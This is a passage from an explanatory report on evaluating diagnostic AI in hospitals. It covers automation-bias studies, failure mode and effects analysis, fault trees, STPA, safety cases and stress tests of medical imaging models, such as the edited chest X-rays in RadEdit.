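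Neither study randomly assigned the software, so differences between patients or facilities may have affected the results. A British trial, *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), had results more favourable to the software. It compared two readers with one reader using the software. Of 227 cancers in women whose mammograms were read both ways, the pair found 199 and the single reader with software found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). The software could apparently be useful in a well-organised programme, but US hospitals had adopted it widely without getting the expected benefit.

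### Automation bias

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how far radiologists trust wrong output. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
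| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when clinicians also saw a heat map.

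The researchers also tested models with a built-in bias, such as one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have exposed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw them. The difference could easily be due to chance, so showing clinicians an explanation is not a reliable safeguard.

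More recent experiments have found the same tendency in other settings. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

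Training does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who received unaltered chatbot advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%.

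### Does a doctor catch the model's errors?

Hospitals often defend an imperfect model by saying that a doctor makes the final decision. Whether this protects patients depends on how the doctor performs on the cases the model gets wrong. For missed disease, the calculation is:

overall miss rate = m × a + (1 − m) × b

Here m is the share of diseased cases the model misses, a is the share of those the doctor also misses, and b is the share of the model's correct warnings the doctor dismisses.

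Suppose the model misses 5% of cancers and the doctor dismisses 2% of its correct warnings. If the doctor misses only 10% of the cancers that the model missed, the overall miss rate is 2.4%. If the doctor misses 60% of them, because they are hard to see or because the lack of a warning is reassuring, the overall rate is 4.9%, barely better than the model's 5% alone. The doctor's miss rate when working alone could be 10% in both cases, so testing the doctor and the model separately would not reveal the difference.

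Frequent false alarms can also increase b. A nurse who receives 24 false sepsis alerts for each true one has good reason to start ignoring all of them. Muting repeated alerts reduces the burden, but it lowered the hourly AUC from 0.62 to 0.53 in Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, probably because early false alerts silenced later alerts that mattered.

There is good evidence that doctors can do better with AI than without it. The 61 doctors in Twilt and colleagues' prostate study increased their average AUC from 0.882 to 0.916 when they used the AI, and results from recent randomised trials of breast screening were also encouraging. However, the prostate AI alone scored 0.947, so the doctors must have overruled some of its correct judgements. The higher average also does not show how many of the AI's mistakes they caught.

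The experiments on automation bias address that question more directly, but the rates they find may not hold in ordinary practice. Researchers usually include far more wrong advice than a good product would give. This could make participants more suspicious than they would be at work, where months of correct outputs can build trust. But participants also know that no real patient is at risk, so they may take less care.

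Doctors who use AI may also become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain the drop. If doctors do lose skill, they would be less able to catch the model's mistakes.

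The claim that a doctor will catch the model's errors is more convincing when the doctor judges the case before seeing the output. Kelly and colleagues simulated this arrangement using past mammograms that radiologists had read without AI. With the AI replacing the second of two human readers, the simulated screening process found 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, and missed 40 that they had found. Automation bias could not have affected the original readings, but it could still affect the specialists who settle disagreements between the reader and the AI. Those specialists had 60% more readings to do in the simulation.

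## Failure mode and effects analysis of a diagnostic model

Recognising the chest-drain problem took a radiologist's knowledge of how doctors treat collapsed lungs. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) applies this kind of knowledge before a hospital relies on a model. A team lists the ways a process could fail, works out the causes and consequences of each, and ranks them to decide which to deal with first.

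### Errors, failure modes, causes and effects

Liu and colleagues define a failure mode as a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions, whereas an error may happen only once. The collapsed-lung model illustrates the main terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A wrong output | The model labels one patient's collapsed lung as normal |
| Failure mode | A tendency to fail under particular conditions | The model often misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain |
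| Cause | The reason for the failure | During training, drains were a good predictor of the label |
| Effect | What follows from the failure | The patient waits for treatment |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm, in ISO's terms | A false "normal" result |

FMEA came from engineering, where a failure mode usually involves a part. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) gives the example of a bearing that cracks or breaks. A diagnostic model can give a wrong answer even when its software runs exactly as its developers built it, so auditors have to look for patterns in its errors.

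Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error if the model clearly reached it by flawed reasoning, because the same reasoning is likely to fail on other patients. By this definition, the model makes an error whenever it recognises a collapsed lung only by the chest drain used to treat it, even though the answer raises its test score.

### What FMEA can find that a test set omits

A test set can reveal a failure only if it contains cases that trigger that failure. FMEA starts from what people know about the task and the consequences of errors, so a team can list a possible failure without having an example of it. For example, a specialist can name a rare disease subtype, and the team can then collect cases of it instead of relying on a random sample to include them.

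FMEA also covers failures that occur before or after the model runs. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* describes a hospital using AI to outline organs and tumours for radiotherapy. In one case, staff kept the AI's default name for a group of lymph nodes instead of using the hospital's standard name, and the treatment plan gave the nodes too low a dose. Measuring the accuracy of the outlines would not have revealed this.

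FMEA cannot measure how often a model fails. A team may correctly suspect that a model misses cases of a certain subtype without knowing whether it misses 5% or 50% of them. To find out, the team has to test the model on those cases.

### From engineering to hospitals

FMEA began in the military and spread to aerospace and then to other industries, including car making (Mauri and Damiani, 2022, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*). Hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. In 2016, a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine published TG-100, a version for radiotherapy that many hospitals have adopted.

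In *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024) proposed using TG-100 for medical AI. They argue that radiotherapy clinics already work safely with complicated machines, some of them one-off prototypes, with many parts that can fail. The clinics do this by checking the whole treatment process, and Mercolli and colleagues think hospitals can handle an unreliable AI model in the same way.

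### The analysis step by step

The team first maps the care pathway. For a model that flags collapsed lungs, a simple map might have six steps: a radiographer takes the X-ray, the network sends it to the model, the model scores it, the software moves flagged X-rays to the top of the queue, a radiologist reads them, and a doctor treats the patient.

Next, the team lists the ways each step could fail and the causes and effects of each failure. Mauri and Damiani suggest asking what could go wrong where two parts of the system meet, how someone could misuse a part, and what has gone wrong with it before. The team should include people from several professions, because a radiographer and a software engineer will think of different problems.

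The team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales:

- **Occurrence (O)** runs from 1 for a frequency below 0.01% to 10 for one above 5%.
- **Severity (S)** runs from 1 for no effect to 10 for a catastrophe.
- **Detectability (D)** runs from 1 for a failure that staff would almost certainly notice to 10 for one they could easily miss. A high score is therefore bad.

Multiplying the ratings gives the risk priority number:

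risk priority number = O × S × D

The number can range from 1 to 1,000. Mercolli and colleagues recommend ignoring existing safety checks in the first round so that these checks do not bias the ratings.

Four rows of the table come from Mercolli and colleagues' example, an AI system that helps doctors interpret scans. The other four rows are invented and describe the collapsed-lung model.

| Failure or cause | O | S | D | Product | Source of ratings |
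|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust model gives a wrong output | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 | Mercolli and colleagues |
| Improper input leads to a wrong output | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 | Mercolli and colleagues |
| Network failure interrupts the data | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 | Mercolli and colleagues |
| Hardware failure affects the output | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Mercolli and colleagues |
| Model misses collapsed lungs without a drain | 4 | 9 | 8 | 288 | Illustrative |
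| Radiologist assumes an unflagged X-ray is normal | 5 | 8 | 7 | 280 | Illustrative |
| New X-ray machine lowers the model's scores | 2 | 9 | 9 | 162 | Illustrative |
| Model mistakes a fold of skin for a collapsed lung | 8 | 3 | 2 | 48 | Illustrative |

Mercolli and colleagues gave the non-robust model the worst detectability rating because doctors might not notice that it had missed a tumour. They expected an improper input, such as a scan outside the model's range, to produce an output that looked wrong. Hardware failures are rare and usually obvious.

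The occurrence rating depends on which patients the team counts. A classifier with 95% sensitivity misses 5% of diseased patients, which is close to the top of the scale. If 1% of the patients scanned have the disease, the same classifier misses it in 0.05% of all patients scanned, which is near the bottom. Either count is reasonable, but a team that mixes them will get a meaningless ranking of failure modes.

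Finally, the team chooses safeguards, or mitigations, for the most serious failures and rates everything again. Suppose the developer retrains the collapsed-lung model on more untreated patients, and tests show it misses fewer of them. The team might lower the occurrence rating from 4 to 2, which would halve the product from 288 to 144. The team repeats the process until it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

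### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues built FMEA into a broader procedure called the medical algorithmic audit, in which a team investigates a model's errors, their causes and their clinical consequences. They adapted it from a framework that Raji and colleagues designed for companies auditing their own AI. The medical audit has five stages, with different work for the developer, who can change the model, and the hospital, which usually can't.

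| Stage | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Defines the intended use | Checks that its own use matches, and defines the intended impact on care |
| Mapping | Lists known risks, including any suggested by the training data | Maps the care pathway and lists its risks, unusual inputs and important patient groups |
| Artifact collection | Documents the training and test data | Documents the data the model receives in use |
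| Testing | Reviews errors, compares patient groups and tries altered inputs | Does the same, with altered inputs if possible |
| Reflection | Retrains the model, moves the threshold or changes the intended use | Adds oversight, restricts use or withdraws the model |

During scoping, the team names outcomes so severe that they should never happen. Surgeons already have such a list, which includes operating on the wrong limb. The team does most of the FMEA during mapping, and the FMEA rankings help the team decide which patient groups are worth the cost of extra labelling.

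"Artifacts" are the documents and materials the auditors need, such as a summary of the model, a description of its data, and a diagram showing how images reach it and which ones the system discards. Auditors also need a way to submit new cases and see the outputs, which Liu and colleagues say developers should provide. They seldom need the training images, because a model can make almost no errors on those and still do badly in a clinic.

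Hospitals may struggle to get this information. Mercolli and colleagues note that manufacturers' risk assessments are generally not public. They recommend that a hospital that cannot assess a model's robustness give the model a high risk priority number and concentrate on safeguards elsewhere in the pathway.

Liu and colleagues leave open who should carry out the audit, which requires clinical, computing and data skills that medical schools do not teach together. In Australia and New Zealand, the radiologists' professional college has recommended that each imaging department appoint a radiologist with the skills to do regular audits.

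### Restricted use, withdrawal and stop thresholds

If auditors confirm a failure mode, the best mitigation depends on its cause. If a model responds to the metal markers on X-rays, a hospital can remove the markers from the images or standardise where radiographers place them. If the training data contain too few examples of a disease, the developer can collect more or give the existing ones more weight in training.

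A hospital can also stop using the model for the patients on whom it fails, but only if staff can identify them before the model runs. Staff can easily send children's X-rays elsewhere, but not those with subtle fractures, because nobody knows which patients have one until someone has read the X-ray. Liu and colleagues warn that restrictions can create a two-tier service in which some groups receive worse care.

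Another option is to keep using the model with more human oversight. This is reasonable when errors are minor or easy to notice, but because of automation bias, a hospital should not assume that a doctor will catch other errors.

If no safeguard is adequate, the hospital can withdraw the model, but sudden withdrawal can also harm patients, for example if the department depends on the model to sort urgent scans. The hospital and developer can settle part of this decision in advance by agreeing on a hard stop threshold, a minimum level of performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the model.

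Chance makes such a threshold difficult to set. Suppose a hospital stops using a model if its sensitivity falls below 85% across 50 confirmed cases of disease, which means at least eight misses. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would have a 12% chance of failing this check, compared with 95% for a model whose sensitivity had fallen to 75%. If 1% of patients have the disease, the hospital would need to scan about 5,000 people to find 50 cases, so a weakened model could remain in use for months.

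Hospitals can look for earlier warnings while they wait. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026) recommends tracking how often the AI and radiologists disagree, comparing results between scanners, and taking particular care after a software update or when new equipment arrives. Disagreements do not show who was right, but a sudden increase is a good reason to investigate.

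### Can a team multiply the ratings?

FMEA's ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which uses FMEA for particle therapy, describes the scores as quantities assigned by experts, not directly measured risks.

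Multiplying ordinal ratings can produce misleading results. A catastrophic but very rare failure rated 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detectability has a product of 30. So does a minor, more common failure rated 3, 5 and 2. The occurrence scale also compresses large differences in frequency. A failure rated 10 for occurrence is at least 500 times as frequent as one rated 1, but the higher rating increases the product only tenfold.

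Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe further problems with multiplying the three ratings. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products, and 24 different combinations of ratings give a product of 120. The effect of changing one rating also depends on the other two, so an extra point of severity can add less to the product for a more severe failure. For example, two failures can both have a product of 192, one with a severity of 3 and other ratings of 8 and 8, and the other with a severity of 8 and other ratings of 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second.

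Liu and colleagues accept that the number is arbitrary. It is meant to rank risks, so that a team knows which need urgent attention and has a baseline for later audits. They say that it does not measure safety and that auditors should not use a cut-off to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

That answers the objection to cut-offs, but the ranking can also depend on arbitrary choices. Suppose a team uses a four-point severity scale and multiplies severity by occurrence. A missed collapsed lung rated 4 for severity and 1 for occurrence scores 4. A needless second X-ray rated 2 for severity and 3 for occurrence scores 6, so it ranks higher. If the team had numbered the same four severity levels 1, 2, 5 and 10, the missed collapsed lung would score 10 and rank first, even though the failures and the order of the levels are the same.

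Mercolli and colleagues rated the non-robust model higher than improper input on all three scales, so it would rank higher however they numbered the levels. But when the ratings conflict, as they do between a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance, the team has to decide which matters more, and ranking by the product of the ratings fixes that choice without justifying it.

### Disagreement between teams

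In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario rated 63 possible radiotherapy failures. They still disagreed after discussing their interpretations, most of all about detectability. This disagreement is a particular concern for diagnostic AI, whose safety often depends on whether a doctor notices the model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues left detectability out of their example audit of a hip-fracture model because staff could not easily detect most of the failures, so the ratings would have been nearly identical.

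Rangel and colleagues also tried action priority, a newer method from the car industry. It replaces multiplication with a table that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority, giving the most weight to severity. They compared it with the usual TG-100 approach, which selects failures in the top quarter by risk priority number and any with a severity of at least 8.

| How the physicists' ratings were combined | Failures selected by TG-100 | Failures selected by action priority |
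|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | 24 | 8 |
| Highest rating from any physicist | 30 | 38 |
| Highest severity, lowest occurrence, average detectability | 30 | 7 |

Rangel and colleagues preferred action priority because it was easier to use and gave clearer instructions. They also thought that disagreements among raters affected it less, but the number of failures on its list ranged from 7 to 38 depending on how they combined the ratings. The list of seven left out a collision between the machine and a patient, which had a severity rating of 9. The study did not test which method better identifies the failures that later harm patients.

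### Failures that nobody lists

A ranking cannot include a failure that nobody thought of. Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to analyse how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics, then compared the teams' lists of possible failures with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved missed doses, an ordinary mistake that neither team had included.

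The teams' ratings did not match the reports well either. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents usually expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have been too pessimistic, or staff may have reported only a fraction of the incidents. There were too few reports to tell which.

*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger comparison of predicted failures with reported incidents. A German radiotherapy department listed 23 failure modes, then collected incident reports for 15 months. Of the 133 relevant reports, 91 matched a listed failure mode, but 68 of those concerned the same one, a missing or wrongly marked organ. The other 42 reports led the department to add 16 failure modes. The added modes had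 risk priority numbers similar to those of the original 23, so the problems the team had missed were not all minor.

One added failure mode involved a deep-learning model that the department was using for research. The model could mark normal tissue as a tumour, for example by mistaking bleeding for a metastasis. Twelve of the original 23 failure modes never appeared in a report. They may still be real, since rare failures may take longer than 15 months to occur and staff do not report everything.

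Language models can help a team identify more possible failure modes. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used four of them to examine the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that automatically plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed the software twice and listed 290 failure modes in the second analysis alone. The language models produced 190 more, of which 79 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant suggestions.

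Experts gave most of the 79 possible failures low ratings, and the product of their ratings averaged 36. The most serious failure, with a product of 360, was that users might skip their own checks because they assumed the software had already done them. The product of the language models' ratings averaged 110, so the models were more useful for suggesting possible failures than for ranking them. Clinical users in South Africa considered several of the top-ranked failures plausible, but most had not happened in their clinics.

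No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether an FMEA of a medical AI system predicted its later failures. Nair and colleagues asked users whether the failures were plausible. *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training* describes a team that calculated risk priority numbers for 41 real incidents, but only after they had happened. To test prediction properly, a team would have to publish its list of possible failures before a model went into use, then compare it with every failure found over the following months. For now, the best evidence comes from drug treatment and radiotherapy, where FMEA anticipated many real failures and missed many others.

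### Fault trees

FMEA starts with individual failures and traces their consequences, while a fault tree starts with a harmful outcome, such as an untreated collapsed lung, and traces back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In the tree, an "or" gate means any one of several events is enough, and an "and" gate means all of them must happen.

Suppose 2% of diseased patients have an unusable X-ray, and the model misses 5% of the rest. Either event leads to a missing warning, so the chance of a missing warning is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%. A missed diagnosis also requires a doctor to overlook the disease, so an "and" gate joins the two failures. If the model misses 5% of cases and the doctor independently misses 10%, both miss the disease in 0.5% of cases.

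Mercolli and colleagues regard "and" gates as safety features and say a hospital could concentrate its safeguards on the doctor's decision. In the next round of FMEA, it could lower the detectability rating for the model's errors. If that rating fell from 10 to 2, the product of the non-robust model's ratings would fall from 240 to 48.

The 0.5% figure is too low if the doctor tends to miss the same cases as the model. If the doctor misses 60% of those cases, the figure rises to 3%. A hospital should therefore measure how often its doctors catch the model's errors before lowering the rating.

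### Hazards when nothing has failed

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. Suppose a model correctly flags a collapsed lung on an X-ray, but the radiologist's screen lists X-rays by arrival time, so nobody opens this one for three hours. The model, the screen and the radiologist all did what the hospital expected, so an FMEA that looks at one part at a time can easily overlook the problem. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* gives such interactions as the main reason engineers developed STPA.

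Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then diagram who or what controls each action and what feedback that controller receives. For each action, they ask what would happen if the controller failed to take it, took it when it was unsafe, took it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. They then work out how each unsafe action could happen.

In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) used STPA to study how doctors work with diagnostic software. They identified 12 unsafe actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. In one scenario, the software gives a technically correct explanation, but the doctor misunderstands it and makes the wrong diagnosis.

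Their analysis deliberately excluded poor data and faulty algorithms, so it would not have found the chest-drain shortcut. They designed an interface to reduce the risks they had identified, but have not yet tested it with doctors. STPA also depends on people thinking of the right scenarios, and no good evidence yet shows that it predicts the failures of diagnostic AI better than FMEA does.

Hospitals can combine these methods. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found 11 studies that used fault trees, nine of which also used FMEA, and six studies that used STPA.

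### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It starts with a specific claim, such as "using this model does not delay the treatment of collapsed lungs in our emergency department." This claim rests on smaller ones, for example that the model detects untreated cases and that radiologists see its warnings promptly, and each of these needs evidence. FMEA, fault trees and STPA can supply the list of dangers the argument must address.

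Hagiwara and colleagues describe two safety-case templates, one for machine learning in general and one for AI used in clinical diagnosis. They object that such approaches concentrate on the model and do not fully address how doctors respond to it. That may be a weakness of the templates more than of safety cases, since a hospital can include claims about its doctors in its safety case.

A more basic concern is that the developer often writes the safety case and wants it to succeed. A long document with a plausible argument can still omit an important danger. The main advantage of a safety case over a table of ratings is that outsiders can examine and challenge its reasoning. An FMEA team can give a model's errors a detectability rating of 2 without explaining why. In a safety case, the team would have to support the claim that doctors catch those errors, ideally with an experiment in which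 doctors see some wrong outputs.

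## Testing a model by hand and under altered inputs

Once an FMEA has listed suspected failures, testers run the model on cases chosen to check for them. Liu and colleagues call testing the hardest part of an audit to standardise, because each system faces different risks.

Testers can do most of this work without seeing the model's code, which developers rarely share.

### Reviewing errors beside correct cases

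The simplest method is for reviewers to examine each false positive and false negative from a test and note what the errors have in common. They also look for surprising errors, such as a missed fracture that any doctor would have seen.

Liu and colleagues add that reviewers benefit from seeing cases the model got right. Suppose a model misses 50 of 1,000 diseased patients, and 20 of those 50 have a pacemaker. Whether the pacemakers matter depends on how common they are among the 950 patients the model correctly identified.

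| | Pacemakers are common | Pacemakers are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Missed patients with a pacemaker, of 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Detected patients with a pacemaker, of 950 | 380 | 38 |
| Miss rate with a pacemaker | 20 / 400 = 5% | 20 / 58 = 34% |
| Miss rate without one | 30 / 600 = 5% | 30 / 942 = 3% |

A reviewer who saw only the errors could not tell these situations apart. Comparing each error with a correct case from a similar patient on the same scanner also helps, because it leaves fewer differences to consider.

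Software can help reviewers spot patterns. Liu and colleagues plotted brain MRI scans from four sources so that similar scans appeared close together. The largest differences were between hospital sites, so a model trained on these scans might learn to recognise the site instead of the disease. Standardising the images reduced these differences.

Error review requires labelled cases and enough errors to compare. A model that is wrong on 2% of a 500-case test set makes only ten errors, and some of those may be mistakes in the labels.

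### Testing groups chosen in advance

Testers can start with the characteristics that most studies already record, such as age, sex and hospital. Liu and colleagues reproduce other researchers' results for a system that detects diabetic eye disease, tested on ten groups of patients. Sensitivity was between 91.8% and 100% in every group, but specificity ranged from 73.3% to 92.2%. The rate of false alarms among eyes that did not need referral was therefore more than three times as high in the worst group as in the best.

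The failure analysis suggests further groups that the records may not identify, such as patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain. When a team chooses among these groups, the consequences of a mistake can matter more than how unusual the image looks. For example, Liu and colleagues point out that doctors often treat non-infectious skin conditions with steroid creams, which can make an infection worse. A team testing a skin classifier would therefore want to know how often it confuses infectious and non-infectious conditions.

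### Difficult, atypical and invalid cases

Clinicians can also try to make the model fail. A radiologist testing a chest X-ray model might submit an X-ray with a very faint tumour, one of a patient with an unusual spine, or one of a knee. The model should reject the knee X-ray, and a confident "no tumour" would be a failure even though it is literally true.

Testers should write down the answer they expect before they see the output, because a wrong answer is easy to excuse afterwards. They should also record the cases the model gets right. Otherwise, a colleague who reads about five failures cannot tell whether they came from ten attempts or a thousand.

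In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) built classifiers that distinguished melanomas from moles in skin images about as well as dermatologists did. They then showed one classifier two conditions absent from its training data: actinic keratoses, which are sun-damaged patches that can become cancerous, and seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless growths. Neither "melanoma" nor "mole" is correct for these conditions, so the classifier's confidence should have been low, but it was similar to its confidence on real melanomas.

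The researchers also trained versions that could decline to answer, but these rejected the unfamiliar conditions no more often than melanomas. A test set of only melanomas and moles could not have exposed this problem, but a dermatologist could have found it in an afternoon by giving the model a few photographs of keratoses.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a stress test, testers alter an input or make it harder. A counterfactual test is a stress test in which they change one feature of a case and check whether the output changes as it should.

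| Change to the image | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Rotate a photograph of a mole | Same diagnosis |
| Move the left or right marker on a chest X-ray | Same diagnosis |
| Remove a chest drain but leave the collapsed lung | Still report a collapsed lung |
| Remove a collapsed lung but leave the drain | Stop reporting a collapsed lung |
| Darken an X-ray until the details disappear | Refuse the image |

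Someone with medical knowledge has to decide how the model should respond to each altered input. Flipping a photograph of a mole makes no medical difference, but flipping a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, which would be an abnormality in a real patient.

Testers do not need to know the true diagnosis to check a model on altered inputs that should leave the diagnosis unchanged, such as rotated photographs. If a classifier calls a mole malignant in the original photograph and benign in the rotated one, one answer must be wrong. Testers can therefore check thousands of images without waiting for biopsies or years of follow-up. However, consistency does not prove accuracy, because a classifier that called every mole benign would pass every rotation test.

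### The prize-winning bone-age model

Doctors use X-rays of a child's hand to estimate bone age, a measure of how mature the skeleton is. A large gap between bone age and actual age can indicate a growth disorder. In 2017 a model from the company 16Bit won a bone-age competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, describe a stress test of this model. They used 1,425 X-rays from the competition and 1,202 from the Digital Hand Atlas, a separate collection. The model did well on the unaltered images from both, so it passed external validation. They then rotated and flipped the X-rays, swapped black and white, added markers, and changed the brightness, contrast and resolution.

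*Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*, a summary of the study, reports that the average error was significantly larger for 15 of 21 alterations. Flipping the image horizontally, changing the contrast or adding an "L" marker made no significant difference on the competition images but increased the error on the Atlas images. A model can therefore seem robust to an alteration on one collection of images but not on another.

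The researchers also counted clinically significant errors, which change whether a child's development counts as normal, delayed or advanced. On the Atlas images, 57% of the alterations significantly changed the rate of these errors. (Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* mistakenly reports that the model made such errors in 57% of its readings.)

With more than a thousand images, even a small increase in error can be statistically significant, so these counts do not show how much worse the model became. The researchers did not check the quality of every altered image, and in a clinic, staff might have corrected an upside-down X-ray before the model received it. But both collections contained carefully selected images, so the model could have done worse on ordinary ones. The results apply only to the version tested, which is no longer publicly available.

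### Repeated photographs of the same mole

Young and colleagues ran a similar test on their skin classifiers by rotating and flipping photographs and changing their brightness and contrast. These changes led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set.

Most of the changes in score were small. For one classifier, the median change in the estimated probability of melanoma was 1.4 percentage points. But a small change can still alter the result when a lesion's score is close to the threshold. The researchers used a threshold of 20.9% for one set of photographs, so a rise from 20% to 21.4% would turn a negative result into a positive one. Testers who looked only at the average change could miss these altered results.

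One objection to stress tests is that computer-altered images may be unrealistic. Young and colleagues could check this because clinic staff had often photographed the same lesion several times in one visit. In photographs from a veterans' remote dermatology service, artificial changes produced inconsistent answers for 16 of 101 lesions (16%), while repeated real photographs did so for 24 of 79 (30%). The real photographs varied in more ways, including angle and magnification, so the artificial changes probably understated the problem.

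A hospital can copy this test cheaply by photographing a few dozen lesions twice. The surgical-ink study used the same idea. Both are convincing because all the images are real and only the conditions differ.

### Editing a disease out of an X-ray

It is harder to get pairs of real images that differ only in whether the patient has a disease. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used a generative model to create synthetic ones. They trained it on 487,680 chest X-rays and their descriptions to turn random noise into a realistic X-ray that matches a given description.

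To edit an existing X-ray, the software adds noise and then removes it while following a new description, such as one for a healthy chest. The user marks one area to change and another to keep. Marking the area to keep is important because the generative model can also learn shortcuts from its training data. When the researchers used an earlier editing method to remove a collapsed lung from an image, the chest drain could disappear too, since the two usually appear together.

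The researchers removed signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 X-rays and signs of collapsed lungs from 628. For each condition, they tested a classifier trained on data with a known bias and another they expected to be more robust.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, biased training data | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, more robust | 74.4% | 76.0% |
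| Collapsed lung, biased training data | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, more robust | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The edited X-rays showed a drain but no collapsed lung, so 17.9% accuracy means that the biased classifier still reported a collapsed lung on 82% of them. The real test set contained only 16 X-rays with this combination, too few to affect the overall score much.

If the editing software had left marks that would confuse any classifier, the more robust classifiers should have failed too. They did not fail on the COVID-19 images, which is good evidence that the editing did not cause the other classifiers' failures there. For collapsed lungs, the more robust classifier still lost 12 percentage points. The researchers think it relied slightly on drains, but imperfect editing could also explain the drop.

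These results show that edited images can expose a shortcut researchers already know about, but not how many commercial products have one. The collapsed-lung test measured false alarms in treated patients, whereas the more dangerous mistake is to miss a collapsed lung in someone without a drain. Testing for that would require editing the drain out of an image that still shows a collapsed lung.

Pérez-García and colleagues also tested models that outline the lungs. On the real test images, a model trained mostly on healthy patients had an overlap score of 97.4 out of 100, while one trained on patients with a range of conditions scored 95.5. After the software added pacemakers to the images, the first model scored 85.0 and the second 87.3. A developer who chose by the original test score would therefore have picked the model that did worse on images with pacemakers.

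The method can only test for failures that someone already suspects, and the software cannot guarantee that an edit changes nothing else in the image. The researchers used another AI model to discard poor edits, and that model may have biases of its own. They acknowledge that a drop in accuracy on edited images does not necessarily predict a drop in the clinic.

### Automatic searches for weak groups

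Clustering can also find weak groups that nobody has suggested. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a widely used method with three steps:

1. A network trained on both images and text converts each case into a list of numbers.
2. An algorithm sorts the cases into clusters, using these numbers, the correct labels and the tested model's outputs.
3. The software compares each cluster with a list of phrases and picks the closest one as a description.

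In the second step, the algorithm looks for clusters that make the data as probable as possible. For each case and cluster, it multiplies four terms:

P(cluster) × P(features given cluster) × P(label given cluster)^γ × P(output given cluster)^γ

The user chooses γ. If γ is 0, the algorithm groups cases only by their content. A higher γ favours clusters with the same kind of error, such as false negatives, but the cases in each cluster may be less similar in content.

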